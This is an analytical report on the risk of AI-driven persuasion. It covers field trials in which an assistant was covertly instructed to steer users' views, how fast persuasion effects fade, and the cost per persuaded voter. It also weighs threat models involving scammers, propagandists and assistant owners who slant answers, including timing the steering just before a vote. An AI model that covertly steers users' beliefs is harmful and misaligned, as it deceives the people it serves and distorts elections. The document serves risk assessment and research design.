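The researchers' defence for not consulting the moderators is weak. They could have asked the moderators for permission privately, without warning the users, and the likelihood of a refusal doesn't excuse not asking. The team later decided not to publish, so other scientists never got a full paper to examine, even though the forum's users had already spent four months confiding in fictitious people.

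### Why eight weeks of hidden persuasion did so little

In the most useful field trial of 2026, Velez and colleagues had an assistant argue quietly about basic income for eight weeks. This moved opinions only about a tenth as far as one open conversation did. The fact that many users never saw the argument explains only part of the gap.

Being in the steered group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. The average effect, 0.05 points on a five-point scale, is roughly that share multiplied by the effect on the people it covers:

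0.05 ≈ 0.51 × 0.09

Lack of exposure therefore cut the effect by about half. But even people exposed to the argument moved by only about 0.09 points, around a fifth of the shift in the open conversation. Multiplying a half by a fifth gives the tenfold gap. In Zaller's terms, both reception and acceptance were lower, and the drop in acceptance was larger.

The most likely reason is that the message was weak. The assistant typically wrote 54 words on basic income in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 in the open chat. Repetition didn't make up for this. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more.

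The instructions could work in better conditions, since a user who raises the subject is much easier to influence than one who asked for a recipe. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues gave the assistant a similar instruction to be positive about social media and paid users to discuss social media with it. This moved users' opinions by 0.17 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income.

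Even this trial didn't quite match ordinary life, because users knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. When too few people had encountered the topic of basic income after five weeks, the researchers added an economics story and topic suggestions to the app, which almost doubled the number who had. An assistant's owner could do the same and has fewer reasons for restraint.

### How quickly the effects fade

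| What people discussed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, with the custom assistant | 3 weeks | 60% |
| British policies, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Harris and Trump, with a chatbot | 1 month | About a third |
| British policies, with the models in the contests | 5–10 months | 14% |
| British policies, with the human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5%, too little to detect |

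In the contests, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

The fading seems to slow down over time. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months, whereas 14% of the models' effect lasted at least that long. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that most people soon return to their earlier views while a few stay persuaded. The lasting effect also makes it harder to argue that volunteers simply told researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep pretending for ten months.

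How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on what the attacker wants. A political campaign can time its conversations for the last week before a vote. A scammer who frightens a woman into putting £10,000 into a bond needs the fear to last only until she signs. A propagandist who wants a country to distrust its courts for a decade has to keep talking to people, and nobody has measured whether a tenth conversation adds to the effect of the first nine or bores them.

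### Which threats depend on the answer

Covert political persuasion depends most on whether the experimental results carry over to ordinary life. A fake resident who messages a stranger about vaccines or taxes needs that stranger to reply, keep reading, believe and remember, but participants in the experiments were paid to do the first two. Campaign chatbots have the same problem. A swarm of accounts that fakes a consensus works differently, through the number of people who seem to agree. None of these experiments tested that, so they provide no evidence for or against it.

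Hidden steering also depends on whether persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life. The eight-week trial is a reason to lower the estimate for slow, quiet campaigns, but a much weaker reason to lower it for questions that users bring to an assistant themselves, such as whether a postponed election is legal.

Experimental evidence on shopping assistants is closer to ordinary use. Salvi and colleagues had people choose a real ebook from a real catalogue, and customers who want a recommendation start the conversation themselves. It is less clear whether the findings apply to larger purchases, since people may take more care over a mortgage than over a novel. Companion apps already have the attention of willing daily users, but nobody has shown how far a user's attachment influences their beliefs or purchases.

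Whether experimental results carry over to ordinary life matters little for fraud. Scams already work on people outside experiments, and a scammer cares about the few who respond rather than the average person. It is still unclear how much language models help scammers, and opinion experiments can't measure this. Extremist recruitment is similar, since the effect on one unusual person matters more than the average effect on ten thousand people.

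### An experiment that could settle it

A good test would message people who never volunteered for a study, count how many ignore the message, and measure what people do later, without lying to anyone. A health service could run one by texting people who are overdue for a flu vaccination and telling them that an AI is available to talk. Half of those who replied, chosen at random, would get a model that argued for the vaccine. The other half would get one that only answered practical questions, such as when the clinic opens. The service would then check medical records to see who got vaccinated.

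Dividing people after they reply makes the test affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, when about half the people would act anyway, the researchers need roughly

people in each group = 3.92 ÷ (difference)²

Detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes 392 people in each group, or 784 replies. If 1.7% of people replied, as they did to one campaign's chatbot in the 2026 midterms, the service would have to send about 46,000 texts. If it instead compared everyone it texted with everyone it didn't, a ten-point effect on the 1.7% who replied would be only 0.17 points overall, and detecting that would take about 1.4 million people in each group.

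Persuading someone to accept a vaccine differs from persuading them to refuse one, so a political campaign should run a second version of the test on a ballot measure. It could add a group that also hears from the other side's chatbot two days later, and survey everyone after one week and three months. Both chatbots would say who sent them, so the test wouldn't cover fake personas. That may matter little, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

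Testing hidden steering requires the cooperation of a developer, who could repeat the eight-week trial with users who had agreed to occasional experiments. The developer should retrain the model as well as change its instructions, and steer users towards something harmless, such as testing their smoke alarms.

If the people who replied to the texts changed their views by close to ten points, sceptics would have to base their case on the 98% who never answered. With a change of only one point, developers would have to stop treating results from paid volunteers as estimates of harm, however many people an attacker could reach.

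## Whether reaching people is what limits an attacker

A chatbot can't change anyone's mind until that person reads what it writes, and getting people to read it costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the combined cost of getting a voter to receive a message and to accept it. The estimate is $48 to $74 per American voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 for political advertising. But this comparison depends on an assumption about how much of each method's effect carries over outside an experiment. If the same share is assumed for both, advertising comes out cheaper.

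### The price of a persuaded voter

The researchers, all at Yale, ran two experiments with 10,417 people, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. In the first experiment, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. Averaged over three questions, the teacher and the chatbot each raised support by 11 or 12 percentage points immediately, and support was still about five points higher five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or posed as a person.

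The second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, on immigration, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of public restrooms. The chatbot again did no better than the humans. Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, where they moved opinion about one and a half times as far as a short human video on immigration and about twice as far as an advertisement on the minimum wage.

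To turn effects into prices, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of reaching one person by the chance that reaching them changes their mind. Their example of ordinary campaigning was a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals told them it cost about $50 per 1,000 views around the 2024 election, or five cents a view. The researchers started from the five-point lasting effect and assumed that 1% of it would survive in real life. That is 0.05 points, or one viewer in 2,000:

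$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

A chatbot can only persuade people who choose to talk to it. The researchers tried three ways of finding such people, and assumed that the conversations would have the full five-point effect, persuading one person in 20.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
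| The same, with an offer of $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money | $2.39 | $48 |

Almost all of this money goes to finding people who will talk to the chatbot. The advertisements that offered no payment reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to it. Recruitment cost $3.63 per conversation. Running the model added about five cents, so a free model would have lowered the cost per persuaded voter by one dollar.

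### A deflator of 1% for one and 100% for the other

A deflator is the fraction of an experimental effect expected to remain under ordinary conditions. To choose one for the advertisement, Chen and colleagues surveyed 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest estimate, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts are overconfident about what persuades people. For the chatbot, they used 100%. They acknowledge both choices as limitations, but both make the chatbot look cheaper, and together they determine the result of the comparison.

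| Share of the effect that survives | Advertisement, per persuaded voter | $3.68 conversation, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for the advertisement, 100% for the conversation (as published) | $100 | $74 |
| 1% for both | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $526 |
| 14% for the advertisement, 60% for the conversation | $7 | $123 |

If both effects shrink by the same proportion outside the experiments, the comparison doesn't change. The conversation then costs about 74 times as much per persuaded voter ($3.68 against five cents). The stronger effects of newer models would reduce that to between 30 and 50 times. Even if the chatbot kept its full experimental effect, a $3.68 conversation would be cheaper per persuaded voter only if the advertisement kept less than about 1.4% of its own.

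The advertisement and the chatbot conversation probably need different discounts. The researchers told participants to watch the video carefully, whereas someone waiting for a YouTube clip can look away until the advertisement ends. A person who types replies to a chatbot must be paying it some attention, so a conversation should keep more of its effect. The researchers also discounted the advertisement's effect more than the experts' answers justified. They had asked the experts how much of an immediate 16-point effect would remain a day later, then applied the answer to an effect that had already faded for five weeks.

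Even so, 100% is far too high an estimate of how much of its effect the chatbot would keep. Participants in the experiments typically sent it four messages, but the figure of $3.68 per conversation counts anyone who sent at least one. When the researchers offered a dollar for taking part, users typed nothing in 59% of the chats. The transcripts also showed that volunteers from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. If a conversation kept 60% of its effect, the highest share any expert estimated for the advertisement, it would still cost $123 per persuaded voter.

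The $7 figure is also unreliable, because it is the median guess of 12 people, and the true effect of an advertisement in a contest between well-known candidates may be close to zero. It is better established that a conversation with a willing stranger costs dollars, while a view of an advertisement costs cents.

### How many strangers will talk

Even an attacker with unlimited money would be limited by how few people respond. In the campaign that offered a dollar, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to about half of American adults, or 130 million people, would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. At the same prices, this would cost around $4 million, which a government or a rich donor could easily afford. But if only 14% of the effect remained, the campaign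 would persuade about 8,000 people, or one in every 16,000 who saw the advertisement.

Other researchers have had similar trouble getting strangers to do things voluntarily. *Follow Nudges without Budges*, a 2025 field experiment, spent $978 on social media advertisements asking people to follow a reliable source of health information. The advertisements got 28,582 views, and each new follower cost about $164. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters to use the assistant in their eight-week trial, and 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100, although enrolling meant months of participation.

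An attacker might get a better response by lying, for instance by posing as a neighbour or offering a prize. But the response might also be worse, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other organisations, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### Where each attacker finds an audience

| Pathway | Source of the audience | What attention costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Influencers, editors and platforms' rankings | Staff and fees, with no reliable price |
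| Private messages | Strangers who reply | Probably dollars per reply |
| Companion app | Existing users | Almost nothing for the owner |
| Widely used assistant | People who ask it questions | Almost nothing for the owner |

Fake accounts start with no followers, so the operations that spread furthest tend to use accounts that already have an audience. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interview Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who measured how well this works. They followed 11 invented stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy's extravagance, which the Russia-linked group Storm-1516 spread over a year and a half. The stories often contained a word that nobody had used about him before, such as Cartier, so the researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned both Zelenskyy and that word.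 In the week after a story appeared, it accounted on average for about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy.

Storm-1516 managed this by having influencers pass the stories to communities that wanted to believe them. A language model can write such a story in seconds, but it doesn't provide influencers to spread it. The 8% is a share of posts, not readers, and would include posts that mocked the story. Linvill thinks changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion. If he is right, this kind of operation needs exposure but very little persuasion.

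Private messages reach one person at a time, and most people ignore them. A growing number of American campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterms, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Assuming a text costs three cents, each reply costs about $1.76 before the chatbot has made any argument.

Prices like these matter much less to a fraudster. If a gang pays $3.68 per conversation and takes $40,000 from one person in every thousand, it spends $3,680 to get each $40,000. It would break even with one victim in about 11,000 conversations, not counting the cost of the weeks of messages that follow. An extremist recruiter may need only one success in total. Reaching strangers is therefore a minor obstacle for both. The time each promising target takes up is a bigger obstacle, and a model can supply that time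 cheaply.

The owner of a companion app already has users, and an outsider who wants to reach them can buy the company. The winning bidder for Character.AI offered about $25 million in cash for a platform with roughly 19 million American accounts not registered to minors, or about $1.30 per account, although many may be dormant. Nothing suggests that this buyer wants to manipulate anyone, but at that price an attacker would pay less for a user's account and chat history than the $3.68 for one short conversation.

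### A small shift among people who already ask

As an invented example, suppose that 100 million people in a country use one assistant, and its owner slants the answers about a referendum just enough to move support among them by a tenth of a percentage point:

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 people

Persuading 100,000 people through conversations with strangers would cost $7.4 million at $74 each, or about $53 million at $526 each, whereas the owner would only have to change an instruction. The resulting shift in opinion would also be so small that it would be very hard to detect. An experiment would need roughly 3.9 million people in each group, and the owner is one of the few organisations with enough users to run it.

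Whether a tenth of a point is realistic depends partly on how often the subject comes up. Politics accounts for about half a percent of American conversations with Claude and ranks 66th of 189 topics, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. Only 3% of the political conversations end in advice or a recommendation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections and voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. On their own platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

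Even these small shares can cover a lot of people. If each of the 100 million users has ten conversations a week, 0.51% is about five million conversations about elections every week, and 0.01% is 100,000 requests for a recommendation. Over eight weeks, each user would have 80 conversations, and if the ones about elections were spread at random, about a third of users would have at least one. The true share is lower if, as is likely, a few enthusiasts have many of them. People who follow politics closely also tend to be the hardest to persuade.

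Someone who asks outright how to vote may be easier to influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than for Nithya Raman, a city council member. Nothing suggests that anyone had slanted the answer, but if the model's owner had wanted to, they would have had an undecided voter's attention for free.

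Such questions also become more common around elections. In states that held primaries in May, the political share of conversations with Claude rose by about 20%. Steering may also have more effect when it is recent. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, hidden steering had about three times its average effect among people whose conversations had given the model an opportunity to steer them in the 24 hours before the survey. The researchers warn against treating that difference as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group. Still, an owner might reasonably wait until the last few days before a vote to steer people.

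Outsiders can also try to reach an assistant's users by publishing material for the assistant to find. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm set up for its client, the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 reports in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. This approach is cheap, but the firm can't make anyone ask a question that the reports would answer.

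### Savings on staff and translation

If finding an audience is the main expense, a slightly better argument won't help an outsider much, and AI may help by making labour cheaper instead. The cost of a conversation is the cost of getting someone's attention plus the cost of talking to them. Suppose a worker on $12 an hour spends ten minutes on each conversation, which costs $2, while a model costs five cents. Recruiting each person through Meta for $3.63 brings the totals to $5.63 and $3.68, so the model saves about a third. If the target makes contact first, perhaps by answering a fake job advertisement, using a model cuts the cost from $2 to five cents. A model therefore saves an attacker the largest share of the cost where attention is already cheap.

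Legitimate campaigns are starting to make these savings. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that chatbots trained to sound like candidates hold personalised conversations with thousands of potential voters at once and record what each voter wants. Some people in the political texting industry expect the chatbots to transform campaigning, while others think texts are an annoying and limited tool that AI won't improve.

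The evidence on covert operators shows which tasks they give to models, but not how much money this saves them. Influence operators have used ChatGPT for reports and editing, and scam compounds have used it for translation, though in 2025 the compounds' trafficked workers still cost less than a model. Nobody seems to have published an operation's wage bill before and after it adopted AI.

Translation may matter more than speed, because it removes a limit that money couldn't easily remove. A propaganda agency in Moscow can hire more Russian writers within a week, but it may struggle to find fluent Amharic writers willing to work for it at any wage. With a model, it could at least attempt a campaign in Ethiopia, although it would still need someone who knew which grievances to mention.

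Cheaper labour also helps groups that could never have afforded staff. *Tailored Truths*, a 2025 experiment on persuasion, suggests that lower costs could let groups with little money try to influence small elections, such as those for local councils and district attorneys. It puts turnout in council elections at about 15%. In a hypothetical town with 20,000 registered voters, that is 3,000 votes, and a candidate trailing by 100 would need to win over 51 of the opponent's voters. At $526 per person, that would cost about $27,000. Conventional advertising might be cheaper, so the main advantage of AI here is that one volunteer could do all the writing and answer every reply.

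### What platforms could measure

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* notes that most people encounter AI content on social media and messaging platforms, so those platforms hold most of the evidence about exposure. Outsiders see little of it. Warren says he and Linvill relied mainly on counts of posts containing certain words because many of the tools now available to researchers don't provide the posts' text.

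Jackson and Hendrix discuss with the two researchers a network of 200,000 accounts that X recently took down. A platform could publish how many real people saw such a network's posts, how many replied, and how many were still replying after a third message. Messaging services could report how many strangers each banned account contacted and how many answered, without reading anyone's messages.

Companies that run assistants and companion apps should report how many different people raise a subject, as well as its share of conversations. In the referendum example, suppose 1% of users ask about the vote in the final month. To change 100,000 minds, the owner would have to persuade one in ten of them, which would take blatant steering that auditors could probably detect. If 30% of users ask, the owner would need to persuade only one in 300.

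Counts from banned accounts would also improve developers' risk assessments. In the vaccine example, the assessor had to guess whether the accounts would reach 500,000 people or two million, but a messaging service that had removed a few such networks would know which figure was closer.
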